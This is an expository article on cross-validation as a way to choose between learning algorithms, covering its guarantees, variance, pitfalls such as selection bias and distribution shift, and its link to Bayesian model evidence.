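# Cross-validation for choosing between learning algorithms, and its relation to Bayesian model evidence

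## Learning algorithms, held-out data and Bayesian evidence

Cross-validation is a statistical method for choosing between ways of making predictions. It trains each candidate on part of a dataset, scores its predictions on the rest, and selects the candidate that predicted best. Bayesian model comparison also chooses between candidates, but it treats each one as a probability distribution over possible datasets and selects the one that assigned the highest probability to the observed data. That probability is called the candidate's evidence, or marginal likelihood.

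Both methods are in daily use, for example to decide which variables belong in a regression or how strongly to smooth a noisy curve. Arlot and Celisse (2009) describe cross-validation and related resampling methods as the most widely used selection procedures in statistical learning in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*. Maximising the evidence is the standard way to set the tuning constants of Gaussian processes, a family of models for unknown functions, as Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues report in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022).

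### Learning algorithms

A learning algorithm is any rule that takes a dataset and returns a predictor. Arlot and Celisse write it as a map

$$\mathcal{A}:\ \bigcup_{n} \Xi^n \to \mathbb{S},$$

where $\Xi$ is the set of possible observations, $\Xi^n$ is the set of datasets containing $n$ of them, and $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of things the rule could return (functions from house size to price, for instance). The union over $n$ matters. The rule has to accept datasets of different sizes, because cross-validation will run it on less data than the analyst has.

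The least-squares algorithm for fitting a straight line finds the line with the smallest sum of squared errors on a dataset. From one set of house sales, it might return a line with a slope of 2,100 dollars per square metre. That slope is a fitted parameter of the predictor, and the algorithm would have returned a different slope from other sales. Some algorithms have no fitted parameters in the ordinary sense. A nearest-neighbour rule, for example, stores the dataset and answers each query with the outcome of the most similar stored case.

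A learning algorithm includes every step that turns the data into a predictor. If an analyst rescales the inputs, drops the variables that look useless and then tunes a smoothing constant, the algorithm is all of these steps, not only the last.

Here, "model" means only a family of probability distributions indexed by parameters, such as all the normal distributions. A model combined with a rule for using data is a learning algorithm. One such rule is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters under which the data were most probable, and another is Bayesian updating. A "candidate" is any algorithm or model being compared.

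### Training error and held-out data

Judging a predictor by how well it fits its own training data can mislead, as a small example shows. Six readings taken at positions 1 to 6 along a bar are 3, 5, 2, 6, 3 and 5. Two algorithms predict a reading from its position. The averaging algorithm ignores position and always predicts the mean of its training data. The copying algorithm predicts the nearest training reading, taking the left-hand one in a tie.

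The six readings have a mean of 4, and the averaging algorithm's average squared error on them is 2. The copying algorithm's error is 0, because the nearest reading to each position is the one taken there. This would be true whatever the readings were, so the perfect fit gives no information about how the algorithm would do at a new position.

Held-out data are observations that the analyst keeps out of training and uses only to score predictions. Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out each observation in turn. Suppose there are six readings and the first is 3. The other five average 4.2, so predicting the first reading from their average gives an error of 1.2. The analyst repeats this for each reading and averages the six squared errors. K-fold cross-validation takes less computation because it splits the data into K parts and holds out one whole part at a time. Leave-p-out cross-validation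 holds out every possible set of p observations, which for six readings and p = 2 means fifteen pairs.

| Average squared error | Averaging | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| On the training data | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Leave-one-out | 2.88 | 7.67 |
| Threefold, parts {1,4}, {2,5}, {3,6} | 2.21 | 7.67 |
| Leave-two-out, all fifteen pairs | 3.00 | 7.47 |

Scoring the algorithms on held-out data reverses their ranking, but the exact numbers depend on the splits. If the three parts had been {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, the threefold error of the averaging algorithm would have been 2.00 instead of 2.21. Its average error over all possible held-out pairs is 3.00. Arlot and Celisse note that schemes which use only some of the possible splits tend to add this kind of variability. But these schemes save computing time. K-fold cross-validation trains each algorithm K times, whereas leaving out every set of 10 observations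 from 100 would mean training it about 17 trillion times.

Each of these schemes uses held-out observations in place of future ones. This is safe if the observations are independent draws from one distribution. The method needs little else, so it applies to almost any algorithm.

### The log score

Squared error suits a predictor that returns a single number. The usual measure for a predictor that returns a probability for each possible outcome is the log score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who gave rain an 80% chance scores $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$ if it rains and $\ln 0.2 \approx -1.61$ if it stays dry. Higher scores are better, and a forecaster who gave the actual outcome zero probability scores minus infinity. For continuous outcomes, the score uses a probability density instead of a probability.

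The logarithmic score is by far the most common choice when an application supplies no loss function of its own, according to *Bayesian cross-validation by parallel Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2023). It is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It is also strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get the highest expected score only by reporting their real probabilities. For someone who believes the chance of rain is 80%, the expected score from announcing a probability $q$ is $0.8\ln q + 0.2\ln(1-q)$, which is highest at $q = 0.8$.

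### From prior to evidence

A Bayesian model is a model together with a prior, a probability distribution over its parameter values before the data come in. Suppose a coin has an unknown probability of heads, $\theta$. A uniform prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The coin then lands heads, heads, tails, heads.

For any particular $\theta$, that sequence has probability $\theta^3(1-\theta)$. Bayes' theorem multiplies this by the prior and rescales the product so that it sums to one over all values of $\theta$:

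$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)} = 20\,\theta^3(1-\theta).$$

The result is the posterior, the updated distribution over $\theta$ after seeing the data $D$. It peaks at 3/4, the share of heads so far. To predict the next toss, a Bayesian does not simply plug in that peak, but averages the prediction over the whole posterior:

$$p(\text{heads} \mid D) = \int_0^1 \theta \cdot 20\,\theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta = \frac{2}{3}.$$

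This is the posterior predictive. In general, after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, it gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$. A Bayesian model maps a dataset to a predictor, so it is a learning algorithm in the sense above.

The evidence is the denominator $p(D)$, which plays no part in comparing one value of $\theta$ with another and which people therefore often ignore:

$$p(D) = \int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta = \frac{1}{20}.$$

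It is the probability that the model gave to the whole sequence before the first toss, averaged over the prior. A rival model might hold that the coin is fair, with $\theta$ fixed at 1/2 and nothing to learn. Its evidence is $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$. The ratio of the two evidences is the Bayes factor, here 1.25 in favour of the fair coin, and it converts prior odds between models into posterior odds:

$$\frac{p(M_1 \mid D)}{p(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)} \times \frac{p(D \mid M_1)}{p(D \mid M_2)}.$$

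Someone who thought the two models equally likely beforehand should now put 5/9, or about 56%, on the fair coin.

That may look odd after three heads in four tosses, since the flexible model with $\theta = 3/4$ gives the sequence probability 0.105, compared with 0.0625 for the fair coin. But the flexible model would reach 0.105 only if its prior put all its weight on $\theta = 3/4$, and its prior is spread over all values of $\theta$. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) describes the evidence as approximately the best-fit probability times an "Occam factor", a number below one that shrinks as the data narrow down the parameters. For the flexible model, the evidence divided by the best-fit probability is about 0.47.

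The effect can be far larger. MacKay compares two explanations of the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. One is the arithmetic progression "add 4", and the other is a cubic formula with fractional coefficients that also reproduces all four numbers but continues with −19.9. He lets the starting number and the step be any integers from −50 to 50, which gives the arithmetic rule an evidence of about 0.0001. The cubic rule has three fractions to choose from similar ranges, and its evidence is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². Although both rules fit perfectly, the evidence favours "add 4" by about forty million to one. MacKay acknowledges that the exact figure depends on the ranges chosen.

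Cross-validation can score the same two coin models. When one of the three heads is held out, the uniform-prior model is fitted to two heads and a tail and gives heads probability 3/5. When the tail is held out, the model is fitted to three heads and gives tails probability 1/5. Its average leave-one-out log score is −0.79, lower than the fair coin's $\ln(1/2) \approx -0.69$, so cross-validation favors the fair coin, as the Bayesian evidence does.

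Bayes factors and cross-validation judge models by different predictions, however. The textbook chapter *Introduction to model comparison* explains that a Bayes factor measures how well each model predicted the data from its prior, while cross-validation measures how well it predicts held-out data after learning from most of the rest. The chapter quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who compared the Bayes factor to a "cruel realist", which penalises a model for poor prior information about its parameters even though "that is not really a fault of the model itself", and cross-validation to a fair judge who wants to see every contestant at its best.

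### What a choice is for

The appropriate approach depends on the analyst's goal, and Arlot and Celisse separate two. In estimation, the goal is a predictor with the smallest possible error, whether or not the chosen candidate is correct. A selection procedure is efficient if the error of its choice approaches that of the best candidate as data accumulate. In identification, the goal is to find the true model, meaning the smallest candidate that contains the distribution the data came from. A procedure has selection consistency if its probability of picking that model tends to one as data accumulate. Identification also makes sense for algorithms that are not probability models, with the fastest-converging algorithm in the role of the true model.

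A method can identify the true model only if that model is among the candidates. Bayesian statisticians call the setting M-closed when one of the candidates is true, and M-open when nobody believes that any of them is. The posterior probability of a model is the probability that it is the true one only in the M-closed setting. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, point out that the evidence is still useful in the M-open setting, where one can read its logarithm as a score for predictions made one observation after another. Most applied work is probably M-open. For example, few people who fit a straight line to house prices believe that a straight line plus noise is the true model of those prices.

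### Where the two methods came from

Researchers tested predictors on fresh data before the practice was called cross-validation. In 1931 the psychologist S. C. Larson randomly split a sample in an educational study to see how much less accurate a regression was outside the data used to fit it. Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey described the leave-one-out scheme in 1968 and remarked that repeating it for every case "squeezes the data almost dry". Larson, Mosteller and Tukey were mostly checking predictors they already had. Stone's *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (1974) used the check to make a choice, then applied it a second time to assess that choice. The choice was between prescriptions, Stone's term for classes of predictors with something left open for the data to settle. He wrote that a prescription is "neither true nor false" but succeeds or fails.

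Stone presented the paper to the Royal Statistical Society in December 1973, to a mixed reception. George Barnard, who opened the discussion, thought sample splitting was one of the most neglected ideas in statistics, but that cross-validation had "a shaky fundament". Seymour Geisser, at the University of Minnesota, had reached the same method independently. He complained that statisticians concentrated on estimating parameters, which nobody can observe, and neglected predicting observable quantities. *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (1975) describes his version, which he called "predictive sample reuse". Arlot and Celisse also credit him with K-fold cross-validation.

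Bayesian evidence has a similarly long history. Lotfi and colleagues trace its use as a quantitative Occam's razor to the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys in 1939. MacKay popularized it in machine learning with a series of papers from 1992 that used it to design small neural networks and set their tuning constants.

From the start, cross-validation had a reputation as the alternative to Bayesian methods. Stone hoped for a route that "smoothly by-passes the Bayesian industrial area". Geisser favoured Bayesian prediction wherever a trustworthy prior and model were available. He classed it as "high structure" and sample reuse, his version of cross-validation, as "low structure". Fong and Holmes still draw this contrast at the start of their abstract, where they pair evidence with Bayesian statistics and cross-validation with "non-Bayesian models". But they then prove that the log evidence is a sum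 of cross-validation scores, and *Introduction to model comparison* treats cross-validation as one of two Bayesian perspectives.

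## How cross-validation chooses between whole learning algorithms

An analyst has data on 1,000 house sales and is considering three very different algorithms for predicting price from size, age and location. A nearest-neighbour rule averages the prices of the ten most similar houses. Ridge regression fits a linear formula but penalises large coefficients. Boosted trees builds several hundred small decision trees in sequence, trains each on the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their predictions.

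Comparing the three by their parameters is hopeless. Ridge regression has a few coefficients, boosted trees have thousands of thresholds, and the nearest-neighbour rule has only a copy of the data. But each algorithm turns a dataset into a function from houses to prices, and ten-fold cross-validation needs nothing more:

1. Shuffle the sales and divide them into ten parts of 100, the same parts for every candidate.
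2. Set the first part aside. Train all three algorithms from scratch on the other 900 sales, and predict the 100 prices in the first part.
3. Write down the errors and throw the three fitted predictors away.
4. Do the same with each of the other nine parts. After 30 trainings, every sale has one held-out prediction from each algorithm.
5. Average each algorithm's 1,000 errors and pick the algorithm with the lowest average.
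6. Train that algorithm once more, on all 1,000 sales, and use the result.

People tend to find step 3 odd. Ridge regression might estimate the price of a square metre at 2,050 dollars in one fold and 2,130 in the next, and both estimates are discarded. The ten fitted predictors share only the algorithm that produced them, so their average score describes the algorithm and not any particular set of coefficients, including the set that step 6 will produce.

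Step 6 is also optional. In *Conditional Super Learner*, Valdes, Interian and colleagues (2021) describe instead keeping the winning algorithm's ten predictors, one from each fold, and averaging their predictions, which needs no further training.

### The selector is itself a learning algorithm

In the general problem described by Arlot and Celisse, there is a family of candidate algorithms $\mathcal{A}_\lambda$, indexed by $\lambda \in \Lambda$. The task is to use the data $D$ to choose an index $\hat\lambda(D)$ and return the predictor $\mathcal{A}_{\hat\lambda(D)}(D)$. They say the main difficulty is that the same data must be used both to train the candidates and to choose between them.

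Cross-validation handles this with $B$ splits of the data into a training part $T_j$ and a held-out part $V_j$. If $\ell(f,\xi)$ is the loss of predictor $f$ on observation $\xi$, the score of a candidate is

$$\widehat{R}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\frac{1}{|V_j|}\sum_{i\in V_j}\ell\big(\mathcal{A}_\lambda(D_{T_j}),\,\xi_i\big), \qquad \hat\lambda(D) = \arg\min_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\widehat{R}(\lambda).$$

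All the usual schemes fit this formula and differ only in the choice of splits. (One variant departs from it: instead of averaging the losses, it lets each split vote for the algorithm that did better there.)

The full procedure takes a dataset, selects an algorithm by cross-validation, trains it on all the data, and returns a predictor. The selector $\mathcal{S}(D) = \mathcal{A}_{\hat\lambda(D)}(D)$ is therefore itself a learning algorithm. An analyst can include it as a candidate in a larger comparison or estimate its error by cross-validation, just as she can with ridge regression.

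Preprocessing and tuning are part of the learning algorithm, so cross-validation has to repeat them in every fold, using only that fold's training data.

Cross-validation can greatly overstate accuracy if variables are selected using all the data beforehand. Suppose there are 20 patients, and that fair coin tosses determined both their outcomes and 1,000 yes-or-no measurements on each of them. Although no measurement predicts anything, there is a 72% chance that at least one matches the outcome in 17 or more patients. If the analyst picks the best-matching measurement on all 20 patients and then cross-validates the rule "predict whatever this measurement shows", she will probably report an accuracy of 85% or more. This happens because the rule needs no further training and every held-out patient already helped to choose the measurement. If each fold picks its own measurement from its own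 training patients, the held-out accuracy averages 50%, as it should. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that when variables are selected outside the resampling, the resampling does not include the variation that selection causes and so cannot measure its effect.

Milder forms of the coin-toss mistake are common. Examples in *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) include selecting features on the whole dataset, normalising the data before splitting it, and using the same test set for repeated decisions.

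Tuning is the most important case. Suppose an analyst wants a fair score for ridge regression with its penalty chosen from 20 candidates. She runs an outer ten-fold cross-validation. Inside each outer training set, she runs a five-fold cross-validation to choose the penalty, retrains with that penalty on the whole outer training set, and only then predicts the outer held-out part. This procedure, called nested cross-validation, takes 10 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 1,010 trainings, plus another 101 to tune and train the final predictor on all the data.

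If the analyst uses nested cross-validation on all three algorithms and picks the one with the best outer score, that score is still slightly optimistic because it is the best of three. Removing this bias requires another layer of nesting or fresh data. The choice of algorithm may still be good.

### A guarantee for the choice

A limit on how far the chosen algorithm can fall short of the best candidate is easiest to derive for a single held-out set. Training turns the $M$ candidates into $M$ fixed predictors. Let $R(f)$ be a predictor's expected loss on a new observation and $\widehat R(f)$ its average loss on $n_v$ held-out observations. Assume that every loss lies between 0 and 1, as when a classifier's loss is 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise, and that the held-out observations are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases.

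For one predictor, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of bounded independent quantities can stray from its expectation, gives

$$P\big(|\widehat R(f) - R(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n_v\varepsilon^2}.$$

Nobody knows beforehand which candidate will win, so all $M$ scores need to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound). Hence the chance that any of the $M$ scores is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2Me^{-2n_v\varepsilon^2}$. Set this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solve:

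$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n_v}}.$$

Let $\hat f$ be the predictor with the lowest held-out loss and $f^*$ the one with the lowest expected loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\hat f) \le \widehat R(\hat f) + \varepsilon \le \widehat R(f^*) + \varepsilon \le R(f^*) + 2\varepsilon.$$

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the scores. The middle step holds because $\hat f$ won, so $f^*$ cannot have scored lower. The excess loss is therefore at most

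$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n_v}}.$$

With 20 candidates, 1,000 held-out observations and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is about 0.116. It rises to about 0.134 with 200 candidates and 0.165 with 20,000. Because the bound depends on the number of candidates only through a logarithm, an analyst can try many algorithms without loosening it much. Tightening it takes far more data, and guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 with 20 candidates requires about 134,000 held-out observations.

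The result has three limits. First, it compares the choice only with the best candidate on the list, so if every candidate is bad, the choice will be bad too. Second, it requires bounded losses, and the log score is unbounded. If the outcomes are discrete and every candidate gives each outcome at least a 1% chance, the log loss stays between 0 and $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, and the bound for 20 candidates grows by that factor to about 0.53. Third, 0.116 is a worst-case figure, and the real shortfall is usually much smaller.

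### Oracle inequalities for several folds

Multi-fold cross-validation averages over several splits with overlapping training sets. Van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan (2006), in *Oracle Inequalities for Multi-fold Cross Validation*, extended this kind of guarantee to it. Their benchmark is an "oracle", the candidate that someone would choose who could compute the true expected loss of every fold's predictor. In simplified form, their theorem reads

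$$\mathbb{E}\,R(\text{chosen}) \;\le\; (1+2a)\;\mathbb{E}\,R(\text{oracle}) \;+\; C_a\,\frac{\ln(1+M)}{n_v^{1/p}},$$

where $p$ is a number between 1 and 2 that depends on how the losses vary, $a$ is a number that the user of the theorem may choose, and $C_a$ is a constant that grows as $a$ shrinks. When $p = 2$, one can set $a = 0$, and the error term falls like $1/\sqrt{n_v}$, just as in the Hoeffding argument. When $p = 1$, it falls like $1/n_v$, but only at the price of a factor slightly above one on the oracle's loss.

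The faster rate matters when the candidates are good. A regression model that contains the truth has an excess loss, measured relative to the best possible predictor, that shrinks like $1/n$, and an error term of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ would be much larger. Cross-validation does better in regular problems, such as squared error with bounded outcomes, because a candidate with a small excess loss $r$ makes nearly the same errors as the best predictor. The variance of the difference between their losses is therefore at most some constant $D$ times $r$. Across $M$ candidates, chance then shifts the held-out comparison by roughly $\sqrt{D\,r\,\ln M/n_v}$. This shift is smaller than $r$ when $r$ exceeds $D\ln M/n_v$, so cross-validation will rarely select a candidate worse than this by chance.

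The theorem's constants are too large to give useful bounds at moderate sample sizes. The $1/n_v$ version has a leading factor of $16\ln(1+M)/n_v$, which is about 0.05 for 20 candidates and 1,000 held-out observations. For losses that can reach one, the remaining terms multiply this by more than one. The theorem is useful for its rate and its generality. It covers regression with unbounded noise as well as classification, and it makes no assumption about how the candidates work.

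It assumes that the held-out part is at least a fixed fraction of the data, so it does not cover leave-one-out. *Asymptotics of Cross-Validated Risk Estimation in Estimator Selection and Performance Assessment* by Dudoit and van der Laan (2003) handles very general losses and estimators, but it also excludes leave-one-out because it requires validation sets that grow without limit. Theory for leave-one-out needs other methods and exists for particular settings, such as nonparametric regression.

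The logarithm also determines how many candidates there can be. If the number of candidates grows like a power of the sample size, $\ln M$ grows only like $\ln n$, and Valdes and colleagues cite a theorem that the cross-validation choice then becomes as good as the oracle's. But a search over every subset of $n$ variables has $2^n$ candidates, so $\ln M/n$ stays at 0.69 however large $n$ is, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Arlot and Celisse report that unbiased estimates of the error fail as a selection criterion in such exponentially large searches, and that a successful criterion needs a much heavier penalty on complexity.

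Another drawback of ten-fold cross-validation is that it compares algorithms trained on 90% of the data, whereas the winner will train on all of it. If boosted trees overtake ridge regression somewhere between 900 and 1,000 sales, cross-validation will favour the wrong one. For a class of density estimators, *Choice of V for V-Fold Cross-Validation in Least-Squares Density Estimation* (2012) gives an oracle inequality whose leading constant is of the order of one divided by the training share, which is 2 for two folds, 1.25 for five and 1.11 for ten. With a fixed number of folds the constant never reaches 1, so this result does not establish that the choice becomes as good as the oracle's.

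### What the score estimates, and how noisy it is

One might want to know the error of the final predictor from step 6, which was trained on this particular dataset, or the algorithm's average error over all the datasets of that size that might have come up. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that, for ordinary least squares, cross-validation is a better estimate of the average error than of the final predictor's error.

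The proof assumes a linear model with normal noise. The final predictor's true error depends only on its fitted coefficients, while the cross-validation score of least squares depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted line. By a classical result, coefficients and residuals are statistically independent given the inputs. So, for fixed inputs, a dataset that produces an unusually bad fit is no more likely than any other to produce a bad cross-validation score. Bates and colleagues show the same for a single train-test split and for the bootstrap.

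This is a problem for someone about to deploy a predictor, but much less of one for choosing between algorithms, because an algorithm's average performance is a natural basis for the choice. The cross-validation score is also noisy, and the usual error bars understate the noise. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 observations and 1,000 features, four of which mattered. Standard 90% confidence intervals, computed from the spread of the held-out losses, missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended coverage. The standard formula treats the held-out losses as independent, but each observation also helped train the predictors tested on the other folds.

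O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, turned this double role into an exact formula in November 2026. Let $v_i$ be observation $i$'s share of all held-out evaluations, and $w_i$ its share of all training use. For any scheme that trains on the same number of observations in every split, the variance of the score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\widehat R) = \sigma_V^2\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i v_i^2 + \sigma_T^2\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i w_i^2 + 2\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i v_i w_i + (\text{interaction terms}),$$

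where the expectations run over the random splits. The constant $\sigma_V^2$ measures how much the loss varies with the observation under test, $\sigma_T^2$ how much an observation affects the algorithm's performance when it is in the training set, and $\gamma$ how the two effects go together. The interaction terms collect the joint effects of two or more observations. The full formula writes them out too, as a finite series that is exact at every sample size.

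K-fold cross-validation holds out each observation once and trains on it in all the other folds. So $v_i = w_i = 1/n$, and the first three terms add up to $(\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_T^2 + 2\gamma)/n$. This sum doesn't depend on the number of folds, so five-fold, ten-fold and leave-one-out cross-validation are equally noisy to first order.

The averaging algorithm of the previous section, which always predicts the mean of its training data, allows an independent check. For $n$ normally distributed readings with variance 1 and K equal parts, its squared-error score has an exact variance of

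$$\frac{2}{n^2}\left[(n-K) + \frac{K^4}{(K-1)^3}\right].$$

One can also separate out the share of this variance that comes from the random division into parts. With 100 readings:

| Number of parts K | Average score | Variance of the score | Share due to the random division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0200 | 0.0228 | 0.0018 |
| 5 | 1.0125 | 0.0210 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 1.0111 | 0.0207 | 0.0001 |
| 100 (leave-one-out) | 1.0101 | 0.0206 | 0 |

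The algorithm has an expected error of 1.0100 when trained on all 100 readings. Leave-one-out comes closest to that figure and also has the smallest variance. The last column shows that repeating ten-fold cross-validation with new shuffles helps little. A thousand repetitions would remove about 0.0001 of a variance of 0.0207. The rest comes from which 100 readings were drawn, and no way of splitting them can reduce it.

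Independent random splits are worse than folds that hold out each observation exactly once. In Monte Carlo cross-validation with ten independent 90/10 splits, some observations are held out three times and others never. For an algorithm whose training terms vanish, as they do for averaging in large samples, the first-order variance is 1.9 times that of ten-fold cross-validation, though both train the algorithm ten times.

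These results contradict a common teaching that leave-one-out is especially noisy because its training sets overlap so much. Baygin and colleagues still list it as potentially high in variance, but O'Connell and Speiser reply that the overlap contributes the same total to the variance for every K. Their first-order result requires that the interaction terms be small and that the fit not depend on the size of the full dataset. They warn that joint effects grow when a prediction rests on only a few training observations, as in a nearest-neighbour rule. A ridge penalty tied to the total sample size violates the second condition. The result also changes for the AUC, a measure that scores pairs of cases and controls, because ordinary K-fold cross-validation compares only pairs in the same part, and the noise from the division increases with K. O'Connell and Speiser checked the formula by simulation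 with a kernel smoother, a method that predicts from a weighted average of nearby outcomes. Across 51 combinations of measure, scheme and sample size, the measured variance was between 0.992 and 1.060 times the predicted variance.

When choosing between two algorithms, the noise in each score matters less than the noise in the difference between the scores. If two classifiers are each wrong 30% of the time and disagree on 2% of cases, each error rate measured on the same 1,000 held-out cases has a standard deviation of about 1.45 percentage points. The difference between the error rates has a standard deviation of only 0.45 points, because most of the noise is common to both and cancels. Cross-validation can therefore often rank algorithms even when it estimates their individual error rates only roughly.

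### Choosing too hard

When we select the classifier with the lowest held-out error, its score is partly due to luck. Suppose 20 classifiers all have a true error rate of 30% and make unrelated mistakes. On 1,000 held-out cases, the best of them will show an error of about 27.3% on average, and the best of 200 will show about 26%. Picking the winner does no harm here because all the classifiers are equally good, but its score underestimates its true error. Selection can pick a worse classifier when the differences due to luck are larger than the real ones.

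Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that minimising cross-validation error can lead to overfitting. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 observations each from a known distribution, and tuned a classifier on each by minimising its four-fold cross-validation error step by step. The cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell for roughly the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, as the tuning began to fit chance features of the sample.

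They then compared two versions of the same classifier on thirteen benchmark datasets. The simple version has one scaling constant for all input variables, while the flexible version has one for each variable. The flexible version contains the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. With cross-validated tuning, it was significantly better on only one dataset and significantly worse on most. On the heart disease data, the flexible version had a better leave-one-out score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%).

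Over-selection is a risk for any criterion computed from a finite sample and then optimised, including the Bayesian evidence. Cawley and Talbot repeated the comparison with Gaussian process classifiers, choosing the constants by maximising the evidence. On the heart data, the flexible version again had the higher evidence, but its test error was 19.8% against 16.7%. For very small datasets, Cawley and Talbot recommend a fully Bayesian treatment that averages over the constants instead of picking one setting. Their other remedies are stopping the tuning early, penalising extreme settings, averaging several tuned settings, and tuning fewer constants.

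The second half of their paper is about reported scores. They tuned a classifier once on all the data, cross-validated it with the tuned constants fixed, and compared the result with proper nested cross-validation. The shortcut gave a lower error on all thirteen datasets, and the difference was statistically significant on eleven. On the thyroid data, the shortcut gave an error of 3.7% and nested cross-validation gave 4.3%, even though the classifier had only two constants to tune.

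A shortcut like this can also change the result of a comparison. Cawley and Talbot ranked three classifiers across the thirteen datasets, tuning all three afresh on every training set, and found them practically tied, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. Then they tuned one of the three by a method common in the literature, fixing its constants at the median of the values from the first five training sets. Its average rank improved to 1.23, a statistically significant win due entirely to the tuning protocol. A comparison is therefore fair only if every candidate is tuned by the same procedure inside the folds.

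### Observations that are not independent

Both the hold-out bound and the oracle inequalities assume independent observations. Medical data often break this assumption because one person contributes many records. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. If the analyst shuffles the segments, every person appears in both the training and test sets of every split. An algorithm can then score well by recognising individuals, and its score estimates performance on new segments from known people. To estimate how well it would diagnose new people, the analyst must hold out all of a person's segments together, which leaves 30 independent units rather than 600. Repeating the procedure with new shuffles of the segments makes the score more stable, but it still doesn't estimate performance on new people.

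Grouping requires independent groups, so it does not help with a single long sequence in which every observation depends on the earlier ones. Aubert, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Model selection for behavioral learning data and applications to contextual bandits*, study how to choose the learning rule that best describes one person learning a task by trial and error. K-fold cross-validation is not available, because the training and held-out parts would depend on each other. Instead, the researcher fits each candidate rule to the first part of the sequence and scores it on the rest, using the log of the probability it gave to each action given everything before. Aubert and colleagues prove an oracle inequality for this procedure, with an error term of order $(\ln n_v + \ln M)/n_v$ for $M$ candidates and $n_v$ later actions. This is the independent-data rate apart from the extra $\ln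 n_v$. The drawbacks are that the method uses only one split and tests each candidate only on the later stage of learning.

### Deployment data unlike the held-out data

The guarantee also assumes that held-out data and future data come from the same distribution. If they do not, let $\Delta(f)$ be the amount by which predictor $f$'s expected loss rises when it moves from the held-out distribution to the real one. The excess loss in deployment, compared with any other candidate $f^*$, is then at most

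$$2\varepsilon + \Delta(\hat f) - \Delta(f^*).$$

If deployment raises every candidate's error by the same amount, cross-validation chooses between them as well as before, though its error estimates are now too low. The choice suffers only when the shift raises error more for some candidates than for others.

*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, September 2026) measured how often this happens in biology. In each replication, the researchers trained the same 48 neural network configurations, which differed in learning rate, regularisation, width and depth. They ranked the networks by loss on validation data from the training regime and by loss on deployment data, then computed the correlation between the two rankings, leaving out networks that had collapsed to a nearly constant output.

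On two tasks about the properties of drug molecules, the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77. It was 0.72 even for a split that the researchers built to make the deployment molecules unlike the training ones. The ranking was unreliable on the other three tasks, where the correlation was 0.19 for predicting how cells respond to drugs absent from training, 0.01 for variants of the enzyme amylase, and −0.10 for a protein task called Hydrophobic Core.

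Validation then helped little in choosing a network. On Hydrophobic Core, the network chosen by validation ordered the deployment proteins with a rank correlation of 0.320, against 0.312 for a network drawn at random from the 48. A better choice was available, since the best of the 48 had a squared error of 20.6, against 22.9 for the chosen network. The drug-response task showed the same pattern, with 0.485 for the chosen network and 0.480 for a random one.

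On Hydrophobic Core, validation tends to miss the best network for deployment because it favours cautious networks that do well within the training range, while deployment requires extrapolation. The training data contain only protein variants of below-median fitness, and every deployment variant is fitter than the fittest training variant. Compared with the network validation picked, the best one for deployment typically had four times the width, about twice the learning rate and less regularisation.

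Nagarsekar and colleagues had hoped that properties of the trained network, such as how sharply its training loss curves around the solution, could replace validation where it fails, but these properties did not work as a replacement. Adding the researchers' own activation-based measure to the validation score made the choice on Hydrophobic Core significantly worse. On amylase, the same measure looked excellent at first, but only because it favoured the collapsed networks, which did little more than predict the training average.

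The remaining option is to make the held-out data more like the deployment data. Baygin and colleagues also advise this, recommending that one first decide what will be new in use and then hold that out. For a predictor that will move to new hospitals, one would hold out whole hospitals, although with only a few of them the estimate will be very uncertain. For Hydrophobic Core, one could hold out the fittest training variants. That would at least reward extrapolation in the right direction, but it would leave an even narrower range for training.

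## Evidence as a sum of cross-validation scores

When the candidates are Bayesian models and the score is the log score, it follows from the rules of probability that the log evidence is exactly a sum of cross-validation scores. This holds even though the evidence is a single integral over the prior and computing it involves no held-out data.

### The chain rule

The probability of two events together is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Applying this repeatedly to a dataset $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and taking logarithms gives

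$$\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

Each term on the right is the log score of a posterior predictive distribution. The first term uses the prior predictive distribution, because no data come before it.

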